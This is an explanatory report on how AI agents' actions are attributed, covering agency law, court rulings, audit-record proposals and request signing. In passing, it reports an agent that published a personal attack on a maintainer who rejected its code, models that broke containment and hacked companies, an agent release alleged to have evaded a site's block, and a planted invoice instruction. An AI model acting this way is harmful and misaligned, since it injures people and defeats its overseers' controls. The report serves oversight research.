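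Flanagan suggests that working out liability may be the most compelling reason to identify an agent. A record can show who was involved and what they had permission to do, but deciding who bears the loss requires a legal rule.

### The law of agency

The law already has rules for people who act for others. Suppose Alice runs her own business and has a human assistant, Ben, who buys office furniture for her:

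- Actual authority is what Alice has told Ben he may do, or what his job implies. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives the example of a whiskey bar's manager who is in charge of the menu and buys mocktail supplies in January.
- Apparent authority is what a seller reasonably believes Ben may do because of how Alice has behaved. If she introduced him as her buyer and later privately told him to stop, a seller who hasn't heard about the change can still hold her to his next order.
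- Ratification is approval after the fact. If Ben orders chairs without permission and Alice, knowing this, decides to keep them, she has to pay for them.
- An undisclosed principal is someone the seller doesn't know about. If Ben has Alice's permission but orders in his own name, the seller can hold Ben to the contract, and usually Alice too once her role comes out.

An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it cannot be an agent in this sense. Courts can apply the same ideas by analogy or treat the software as a tool.

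Actual authority applies fairly well to software, because Alice can limit what software may do just as she can limit what Ben may do. But a valid token is only partial evidence of what she allowed.

Apparent authority could bind Alice to a purchase she had forbidden. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *Agentic AI Part II*, expects the answer to depend on what a consumer actually delegated and on whether the way they set up the agent gave others reason to rely on it. An agent's claim to represent Alice shouldn't be enough, because apparent authority must come from something the principal did. The same doctrine can bind a business. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer-service chatbot that gave a customer an invalid code. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, but the article raises the question of whether a customer may rely on promises made through a company's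 official channel.

Ratification requires Alice to know what she is approving. If the log shows every purchase as her own, she may not notice that the agent bought something without permission, so her silence is poor evidence that she approved it.

The undisclosed-principal case fits software worst. When Ben hides Alice's role, the seller can still sue Ben. If the agent is software, the seller has no such option, because software has no money and no court can order it to pay. A shared password reverses the situation, so that the seller knows about Alice but not about the agent.

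Alice could also sue or dismiss Ben for exceeding his authority. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use agency law to identify what might go wrong and then look for remedies in software. In their view, ordinary software design can address several of these problems, arguably more strongly than the law disciplines a human agent. For example, a server can refuse an unauthorised payment that Ben could have made and been disciplined for afterwards.

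### Electronic agents as tools

The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 treats an "electronic agent" as a tool of the person who uses it, which avoids the question of whether software can be an agent. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, reproduced in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The intention that a contract normally requires comes from people's decision to program and use the machines.

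Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Any kind of evidence can be used to prove this, including evidence from a security procedure. A person's acts include those of their electronic agent, so if Alice's agent orders chairs, the order is hers even if she shows that the software clicked the button. But the seller has to prove that the agent was hers.

The Act gives her less help with mistakes. Section 10 may let her undo a purchase if she mistypes an order to a shop's electronic agent and the shop gave her no chance to correct the error. That right covers only errors by individuals, so an error by her own agent falls under the general law of mistake or the terms of the contract. The Act also leaves payment systems to other laws, so it would not determine who bears the loss from the transfer to the thief.

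Its drafters assumed that electronic agents would work within preset programming. They foresaw that software might one day act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt won compensation for a mistake by the airline's chatbot. Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot said that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt relied on this, booked two flights and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because the policy on another page of its website did not allow applications after travel.

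Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

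The decision rests on negligence, so the tribunal did not need to decide whether a chatbot can have apparent authority. It is also a small-claims ruling that other courts need not follow. Most importantly for misattribution, nobody disputed where the words came from. Moffatt had a screenshot, and the chatbot was on Air Canada's site.

A German court reached a similar result in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's business.

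Responsibility is harder to assign when a customer sends another company's agent to a website. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. In March 2026 a US district court barred Perplexity from offering this service. As JOLT Digest explains, the court distinguished a user's permission from the website's, which Amazon had withdrawn. The Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal computer-crime statute because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place in September.

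The law firm ZwillGen concludes that an agent's developer is not automatically responsible for what the agent does, even if the developer supplies instructions that help it carry out the user's task. Comet runs on the user's own computer, so a court might decide differently about an agent that runs on its developer's servers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses how narrow the ruling is. The case continues, and the ruling does not determine who would pay if Comet bought the wrong thing. But if other courts extend its reasoning, they may treat a user as the actor even if that user typed one sentence and did not see most of what followed.

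### The moral crumple zone

Even an accurate record of who did what can put the blame on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. (Elish's "operator" is the person at the controls, who in Alice's case would be Alice herself and not the company that deployed the agent.)

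One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Control room staff shut off pumps cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline gave the cause as "human error". A log of who pressed which button would have correctly recorded that the staff shut off the pumps, but not the reasons.

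In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The car's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the vehicle's built-in automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. The driver may have shared the blame, since there were questions about whether she had been looking at her phone, but she had not designed the software or disabled the automatic braking.

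Approval prompts can put Alice in the same position. Suppose the log accurately records that the office agent made a payment for her and that she approved it at 14:02. That may have been her sixtieth prompt of the day, and by their sixtieth, Anthropic's testers were approving nearly every dangerous command. Her employer chose the agent, decided what it could access and left the supplier accounts unchecked. If investigators look only at the log, they will blame Alice for all of that.

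Elish does not think this happens in every automated system. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, while its display showed technicians that it had not delivered the dose. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose. By then, after months of inquiries, investigators had examined the machine and traced the fault to the manufacturer, so the technicians escaped blame.

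Elish's article is about public blame, not legal liability, so it does not show that courts would treat Alice unfairly. It does suggest that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights. Alice would have a better defence if the record included the agent's instructions, the invoice it read and the screen she saw, because she could then show what she could have known.

### Making the operator pay

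The law can hold an agent's operator liable no matter which actor is named in the log. Air Canada had to pay its customer Moffatt even though no one established which employee set up the chatbot or why it gave the wrong answer. It makes no difference to a customer like Moffatt if a company's records confuse two of its own agents. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa.

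This is a strong reply to the idea that autonomous software leaves nobody responsible. It also gives operators a reason to keep good records, which they will need to recover money from a supplier or correct the fault. But it protects outsiders better than employees. Alice's company could compensate the printing firm for a late payment and still dismiss Alice because of what the log showed.

Under negligence, a victim can recover damages from an operator only by proving that it failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether this standard is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent will harm others. If a careful operator's agent still caused damage, the victim could bear the loss.

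Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, applies strict liability to defective products and treats software and AI as products, as *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes. A claim against the maker would not depend on whether the log named Alice or the agent, but the claimant would still have to show that the product was defective. That could be difficult if the agent was following its operator's reckless instructions, because it may have been working as its maker designed it.

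Even when everyone knows whose agent acted, it can be unclear who is responsible. After models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of containment and hacked other companies, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer in the law.

### When nobody can find the operator

The case of MJ Rathbun began when Shambaugh, who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change from the agent. The agent researched him and published a 1,100-word post attacking him by name. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping". The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online.

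Shambaugh knew the agent's name and its account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but neither identified the person running it. He analysed its public activity and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a long break and had published the attack eight hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time, though the activity could not show who had instructed it. He asked in The Shamblog for whoever ran the agent to come forward and prove the connection by posting a unique key from one of its accounts.

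The operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment in which an agent would fix bugs in scientific software. They said they had supervised the agent little, mostly through replies of five to ten words, and had not ordered the attack or read it before publication. The agent ran on OpenClaw, with a "soul" document that described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

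Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. These are one victim's estimates, though he gives evidence for each. The posts came too quickly for a person to have written them by hand, and their style differed from the operator's. But the operator had reason to play down their role, and nobody could check their statement against a full log. The case may therefore involve a second misattribution, in which an agent is blamed for something a person ordered.

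A rule that operators are always liable would make these odds matter less, since the operator set up the agent and kept it running for six days after the attack. But Shambaugh would still have to identify the operator to sue. He found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them because he did not want to start a witch hunt. A court might be able to order GitHub or a model supplier to identify a customer, but that takes time and money, and the account details may be false.

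Shambaugh contrasts this with an error by the news site Ars Technica. One of its reporters used AI while covering the story and published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. The site admitted the error, the reporter apologised and took responsibility, and readers knew whom to criticise. AI had produced false material about Shambaugh in both cases, but only the Ars Technica case involved a named reporter and a publication with a reputation to protect.

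He calls for rules that would make operators liable, make agents traceable to their owners and require platforms to enforce both. Such rules would work best where an agent depends on companies that know who their customers are. MJ Rathbun's operator had switched between models from several suppliers, so no single company could see all of the agent's activity. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer doesn't need a model supplier, so investigators would have only what the agent's accounts and internet connection reveal.

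## How does misattribution weaken oversight of AI agents?

A company that runs its own agents knows who answers for them, but its staff still have to notice when an agent goes wrong, stop it, work out what happened and check whether other agents have the same fault. If the records list the wrong actor, the staff may watch, stop or repair the wrong program.

### What an overseer has to identify

To notice when an agent behaves unusually, an overseer needs a record of its usual activity, separate from that of the people it works for. Mixing the two also helps human intruders. Companies often look for stolen accounts by watching for logins at odd hours or requests that come faster than a person could type. If an agent works through the night under an employee's account, such activity becomes normal for that account, and a thief who has the password can go unnoticed.

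To stop an agent, an administrator has to find the running instance and every credential it holds. Ending only the agent's process may leave a second copy running with the same credential, and the agent may keep running with another credential if the administrator revokes only one.

To reconstruct an incident, an investigator needs to know which instance acted, for whom, in which session, and with what permissions at that moment, since permissions can change during a job.

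To find other agents with the same fault, an overseer needs to know what the agents have in common. If a badly worded prompt caused the failure, the overseer has to find every agent that uses that version of the prompt. The overseer can't find them from the failed instance's ID unless the record also lists that instance's model, software and configuration.

### 200 calls under one name

Suppose the office agent and an invoice agent both log in to the company's supplier database as Alice. On Tuesday the log lists 200 calls under her name. She made 25 of them, the office agent made 140 and the invoice agent made 35. One of the invoice agent's calls deleted the record of a supplier that the company still uses.

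On a normal day, Alice makes 25 calls, the office agent 140 and the invoice agent five, for a total of 170. The invoice agent's activity has therefore risen sevenfold, which would worry anyone who could see it. But the log shows only an 18% rise in Alice's total, and the office agent alone can cause a rise that large on a busy day.

| | The log names only Alice | Each program labels its calls, but all share Alice's login | Each agent has its own credential |
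|---|---|---|---|
| What a monitor can detect | A rise from 170 calls to 200 | A rise from 5 calls to 35, if the labels are honest | A rise from 5 calls to 35 |
| What an administrator can revoke | Alice's login, which stops all three | Alice's login, which stops all three | The invoice agent's credential |
| Where an investigator starts after the deletion | One name that covers three actors | The invoice agent, if the labels are honest | The invoice agent |

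If the log names only Alice, an investigator may wrongly suspect the office agent because it made 70% of the calls. Revoking Alice's login would stop the agent responsible, but on a day like Tuesday it would also block the 165 calls that she and the office agent made.

Labels would help with ordinary mistakes, but a faulty or hijacked agent could put another program's label on its calls. An analyst could also try to separate the three by timing or network address, though agents running on Alice's own computer may share her address.

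Even with separate credentials, a monitor that only counts calls would not have flagged the deletion if the invoice agent had kept to its usual total of five calls.

### How many organisations can tell agents from people

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) gives the most direct figure. In a January survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 68% could not clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the 68% could not "very clearly" distinguish them, which is a weaker claim because some of those respondents may distinguish them fairly well.

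The same survey offers a likely reason. 43% of organisations ran agents on shared service accounts, and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Yet the most common way to contain an agent, at 49%, was to disable its identity or revoke its tokens. Doing this on a shared account also cuts off everyone else who uses it. Another 42% would shut down the computing environment where the agent runs. This can leave Alice's login working, provided someone knows which environment to shut down.

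The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, ran the survey with funding from Aembit, which sells identity software for AI agents. Aembit also helped write the questions, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Arkose Labs, a security company that also has products to sell, reports that only 26% of security leaders were very confident they could prove an agent's involvement in an incident.

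Answers also depend on whom a survey asks. In one survey described in ASIS International's *5 Survey Takeaways About Agentic AI Risk Management*, 65% of top executives and 35% of staff said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to certain kinds of AI misuse. The surveys are reasonable evidence that the problem is common, but their exact percentages deserve little weight. A test that gave security teams a log of mixed activity and counted how many calls they attributed correctly would be more convincing.

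### The auditing architecture proposed at the IETF

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) distinguishes auditing from the logging that most systems already do. An ordinary log might record "payment executed" but not who requested or approved the payment. An audit trail links the user's request, the permissions that followed from it and the resulting action, even across different companies' systems. It should also let an outsider check the result without trusting the agent.

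They propose four types of record. If Alice's company gave each agent its own identity and adopted the scheme, Tuesday's deletion might produce these:

1. At 09:00 Alice asks the office agent to clean up duplicate entries in the supplier database. An **interaction record** stores her request.
2. The office agent passes the job to the invoice agent, with permission to edit suppliers until 10:00. A **delegation record** names both agents, the permission and the time limit.
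3. At 09:20 the office agent asks Alice whether it may also delete entries, and she agrees. An **authorisation transition record** shows the office agent's permissions before and after.
4. At 09:31 the invoice agent deletes the supplier. An **action record** captures the event at the point where it took effect.

The action record might look like this, with field names adapted from Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples:

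```json
{
  "event_id": "act-456",
  "trace_id": "trace-abc",
  "parent_id": "del-789",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-01T09:31:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "invoice-agent" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "alice" },
  "action": {
    "target": "suppliers.example.com",
    "operation": "delete_supplier"
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["alice", "office-agent", "invoice-agent"],
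  "authorization": { "scope": ["suppliers.edit"] }
}
```

All four records carry the same "trace_id", so an investigator can collect them from different systems. The "parent_id" points to an earlier event, here the delegation from the office agent. The record also shows that the invoice agent deleted a supplier when it had permission only to edit. Alice had approved deletions by the office agent, but nobody had passed that permission on to the invoice agent. The company now knows it has to repair the database's permission check as well as the agent.

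Two further mechanisms make the records harder to falsify. A record can include attestation evidence, or a reference to it, which helps establish that the record is authentic and could also help the company find other agents with the same configuration. The second mechanism is a transparency log, a register to which entries can only be added. The log returns a receipt for each record, and after that nobody can credibly deny that the record existed or change it unnoticed. (These receipts cover audit records, whereas McGuinness's actor receipts cover the list of actors in a token.) A company may use either mechanism, both or neither, depending on how strong its evidence has to be.

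The architecture is meant for use after an incident. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave open whether the same records could drive a live monitor, so the proposal helps more with reconstructing an incident than with detecting or stopping one. They also list cases it can't solve, such as a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among operators in every role.

Kieran Sweeney, who is building a product for delegating credentials, pointed out on an IETF mailing list that many shopping sites don't offer OAuth to agents. The only evidence of a login may be a session cookie, and the shop may not see that the customer delegated anything to an agent. Sweeney asked for evidence that attaches to the action, whatever kind of login the site uses.

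The proposal has progressed slowly at the IETF. In May, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF holds for initial discussion of a topic and which could lead to a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history contains no explanation. The IETF's July meeting did include a session on agent communication protocols.

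Flanagan confirms that the AUDIT session took place at the November meeting in San Francisco. The IETF set aside half an hour for open discussion of the group's scope and charter, and barred presentations of particular solutions. It is unclear what the participants concluded or whether the IETF will form a working group. The architecture is still a proposal by two people, and its field names are placeholders.

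### Who acted and why

The main objection to relying on such records is that they show who acted but not why. The invoice agent may have deleted the supplier because its prompt was badly worded, because the model confused two similar names, or because someone had planted an instruction in an invoice, and each cause needs a different fix.

The company could ask the agent for its reasons, but the same model would generate the answer, and its explanation may be plausible yet have little to do with what caused the deletion. If an attacker's text is still influencing the model, the explanation may be deliberately misleading. Signing the explanation would not make it true, and a transparency receipt would prove only that the agent had given it by a certain time.

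Kühlewind and Birkholz largely accept this objection. They treat the agent as untrusted and argue that its own records can be useful but cannot settle a dispute with an outsider. They therefore want an independent auditing service, and want the database to record the request as it arrived, whatever the agent reports. Their scheme also allows each agent to keep its own audit store and send copies of its records to the agents it deals with. This is simpler to run but requires more trust in whoever operates the agent.

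Independent evidence about the cause has to come from the material the agent worked with, such as its prompt, the messages it received and the invoices it read. The words "delete this supplier" in white text would be strong evidence. The company could also rerun the job several times with and without those words and compare the results.

To find out why an agent acted, an investigator must first know which agent it was. With a correct actor record, the company can start with the prompt and documents behind the invoice agent's 35 calls. Without one, it must also consider Alice's own actions and the office agent's 140 calls, and it may mistake something among them for the cause.

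### When every agent leaves the problem to another

Some failures are not caused by any single action. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each made up of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They had two goals, to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be:

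(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents could not meet both goals, so the researchers could measure how far each group sacrificed safety to save money. Teams generally sacrificed more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

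Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Much of this gap seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it missed sick patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they had discovered it. When the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the gap shrank to four points and was no longer statistically significant.

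This is good but not conclusive evidence for the explanation. The researchers did not assign testing at random, so something else about a run could have affected both the testing and the result. Another Claude model labelled the behaviour and had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every label with a quotation. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. Mythos Preview also had the smallest gap on that task, at three points.

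Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Making one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file, worked better. In the sepsis task, this raised the teams' score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points, and the combination was the most reliable remedy in both programming tasks.

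Naming a responsible agent in this way is different from binding an identity to it. Every agent in these teams already had its own task and transcript, so the researchers could tell which agent had done what, but the teams still did worse. The safety lead received a duty to check the whole system and the power to repair it, and a credential provides neither. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test whether agents behave more carefully when they know that records will identify them, so binding an identity might still have an effect of its own.

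Action records also show little about omissions. If eight programmers each finish their part correctly and nobody tests the whole, the company has accurate records of the completed work but no record that the test was missed. If an agent has been named safety lead, an investigator can ask whether that agent ran the test. Kühlewind and Birkholz's scheme can similarly record that an agent failed to refer an action to a person, if someone decided beforehand which actions it had to refer.

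## How much should an agent have to reveal about itself and its user?

Unlike a company with its own agents, a website can only ask visiting agents for information and decide how to treat those that refuse. Some of that information will be about the agent, and some about the person who sent it.

### What a website might ask

Suppose Alice sends a shopping agent to buy a desk chair. The shop might want to know five things:

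| What the shop wants to know | Why | What may be enough instead |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the visitor is an agent | To manage traffic, or to offer prices in a form that software can read easily | A limit on requests that applies to every visitor |
| Which company runs it | To report a fault, block a careless company or claim damages | Proof that the company is on a register |
| Which instance it is | To stop one faulty copy without blocking the rest | A random number that lasts for one visit |
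| Whom it serves | To deliver the chair, check an account or collect a debt | Proof of payment or permission |
| What Alice told it to do | To check that the order is within her limits | The limits that apply to this order |

Flanagan points out that these purposes require very different information, and that some do not require identifying the agent. If Alice has a prepaid voucher for one chair, her agent can present the voucher and receive a collection code. The shop has to check that the voucher is genuine and unused, but it does not need her name. It would need a way to reach her if it sold her the chair on credit or later had to recall it.

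### Signing requests on the open web

Web browsers and automated programs traditionally identify themselves with a "user-agent string", a line of text in each request. The sender can write anything there, so an agent can pass for an ordinary browser, and a hostile program can use the name of a respectable agent.

Web Bot Auth, under development at the IETF, adds a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft. For Alice's agent, it would work like this:

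1. The company that runs the agent generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. When the agent requests a page, it names that website in a "Signature-Agent" header and signs parts of the request with the private key.
4. The shop fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the shop applies whatever rules it has for that company's agents.

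A simplified request might contain:

```
GET /chairs/42
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: ("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796137200; expires=1796137260; keyid="key-7"
Signature: (a long string of characters)
```

Here "@authority" stands for the shop's domain. The signature covers the domain, so another site that receives a signed request from the agent cannot reuse that request at this shop. The signature is valid for the one minute between the two times.

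The signature proves only that the sender had a key belonging to agents.example. Anyone can register a domain, so the company behind it may be dishonest. The signature does not identify Alice or show that she wanted a chair, and if every copy of the agent uses the same key, it does not identify the instance either. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) proposes a "Signature Agent Card" that a company can publish to state its agent's identity, purpose and expected rate of requests, but the company writes the card itself.

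The scheme lets honest companies prove who they are, but it does not expose agents whose makers chose not to sign, because an unsigned request may also come from a person.

It also works poorly for agents that run on their users' own computers. If every copy contained the same private key, someone could extract it and impersonate them all. If each copy had its own key, every site Alice visited would see the same public key and could use it to track her better than with a cookie. The company could instead sign each request on its own servers, but it would then learn which sites she visits.

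### The case for disclosure

Agents that log in as their users make it harder for shops, as well as employers, to spot stolen accounts. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to the AI company Perplexity that it was deliberately hiding its Comet browser's agent, which interfered with Amazon's management of security risks. Amazon also objected that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories but disclaimed responsibility for keeping them safe. Perplexity replied that users' credentials stay on their own devices, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

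Disclosure also helps with abuse that involves no theft. If a faulty agent requests the same page thousands of times an hour, a shop that knows which company runs it can slow down only that company's agents. If an agent orders 40 chairs instead of one, the shop needs somebody to contact, whatever the law says about who pays. After the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh, he knew the agent's name but had nobody to contact for six days.

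Amazon also argues that a business should be able to choose whom it deals with. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which Amazon thinks should operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. This argument goes beyond security, because it would let a shop turn away an agent that had done nothing wrong.

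### The case against

Flanagan worries most that the information agents exchange to establish trust could let different services link one person's activities. A landlord, a pharmacy and a recruiter each see a small part of Alice's life. If her agent gives all of them the same identifier, anyone who obtains their records can combine them.

An agent can also reveal why Alice is visiting. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks for a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An ordinary visit to an airline's website would reveal little of this. The airline may need to know about the medical condition, but not about the interview. Flanagan describes what could happen and does not measure how often it does.

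Limiting what an agent reveals conflicts with the need for good evidence. A full record of Alice's instructions would help her show that she never told the office agent to pay a thief, but it would also expose her purposes to everyone who received it. The company could keep the full record and send the shop only the limits for the purchase, but an investigator would then have to get the record from the company.

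Sites can also use disclosure to shut out competitors. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that Amazon told "ChatGPT-User", the agent ChatGPT uses to fetch live information, to stay off its site. Such a rule is possible because the agent gives its name. Amazon may have had good reasons, but it also has a commercial interest in people seeing its pages. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* puts Amazon's advertising business at $68.6 billion, and an agent can complete a purchase without its user seeing any ads. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, Rufus.

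### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet's agent shops inside the user's own Amazon account. Amazon alleged that it could not tell the agent's activity from a person's, which makes this impersonation in the technical sense, even though the user had agreed to it.

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves in the user-agent string. They also forbid agents to mimic human behaviour, according to ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) notes that the terms limit agents to the public parts of the site. Perplexity's agent, Comet, would therefore have had to stay out of customers' accounts, where they buy things, even if it had identified itself. Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder*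 (2026).

Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and sued Perplexity that November under federal and California computer-crime laws. The complaint alleges that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall* reports that Perplexity argued an agent has its user's permissions. Perplexity also called the suit an attempt to suppress a competitor.

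Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* when she granted the March 2026 injunction against Perplexity, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Facebook had won that earlier case against a company that had its users' permission but not Facebook's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and lifted it in August.

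The appeals court based its finding that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers on how Comet works. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, and the browser on the user's computer then contacts Amazon. The judges therefore treated the agent as the user's tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to Eric Goldman's blog.

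The ruling did not settle whether an agent has to identify itself. In a footnote, the court said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. The duty to disclose could therefore fall on Alice, who accepted those terms but did not design the agent and may not know what it puts in its requests. Goldman warns that if more sites set such terms, people could face serious legal risk unless they checked every service before using it.

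The injunction is gone, but the lawsuit continues. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. According to Constantin, it also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can show that those servers did more than the judges understood, it could challenge the finding that only the user gained access.

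The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods. The block suggests that a large site can sometimes recognise an agent that does not identify itself, which somewhat weakens the security argument for disclosure. Smaller shops may not be able to do this.

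Both companies' conduct suggests that a voluntary rule probably wouldn't work. Behaviour like Perplexity's alleged evasion leads sites to demand identification, but a company has little reason to identify its agent if sites will then ban it.

### Revealing less

Three older techniques could give a shop some assurance without revealing Alice's name. To see how each would limit an investigator, suppose a fraudster's agent uses stolen cards to buy one chair from each of ten shops.

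With a group signature, a shop can check that a registered member signed an order without learning which one. An authority checks each member's identity and gives each a different private key, but shops verify all the signatures with one public key. An "opener" with a special key can identify the signer. After the fraud, a shop could send its signed order to the opener and ask for the name.

The agent goes on buying while the investigator waits for the opener to agree, which may take a court order. In the basic design, the shops also cannot tell that one member signed all ten orders. The opener is an attractive target, since anyone who steals its key can unmask every member. Splitting the key between two organisations reduces that risk, but the investigator then needs help from both. The name the opener reveals may belong to someone whose identity the fraudster stole.

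**Credentials that reveal one attribute at a time.** Suppose Alice's bank issues a credential with several facts about her. For each fact it picks a random number, called a salt, and computes

h = H(salt, fact)

where H is a hash function. The bank signs the list of hashes. To prove that Alice is over 18, her agent sends the signed list, that one fact and its salt. The shop recomputes the hash and finds it on the list, while the other facts stay hidden. But the list and its signature are the same each time, so two shops could match them. Alice therefore needs a supply of single-use credentials, or a more advanced kind of signature that lets her agent produce a fresh proof for each shop.

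If the fraudster had such credentials, the ten shops might know only that the customer was over 18. The investigator could not identify the fraudster unless the bank had recorded which credentials it gave to whom. If it had, the bank and a shop could also identify honest customers by comparing records.

**A different identifier for each service.** OpenID Connect already supports this. An identity provider can compute

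identifier = H(service, account, secret salt)

so that Alice's agent has one identifier at the furniture shop and an unrelated one at the pharmacy. Each can recognise the agent when it returns, and block it if it misbehaves, but they cannot match the two identifiers. They may still match her delivery address or card number.

The fraudster would look like ten different customers, each buying one chair from a different shop, so the shops might not notice a pattern. An investigator who suspected fraud could ask the identity provider to link the identifiers. This is usually simpler than opening a group signature, but it requires a provider that knows every service Alice uses.

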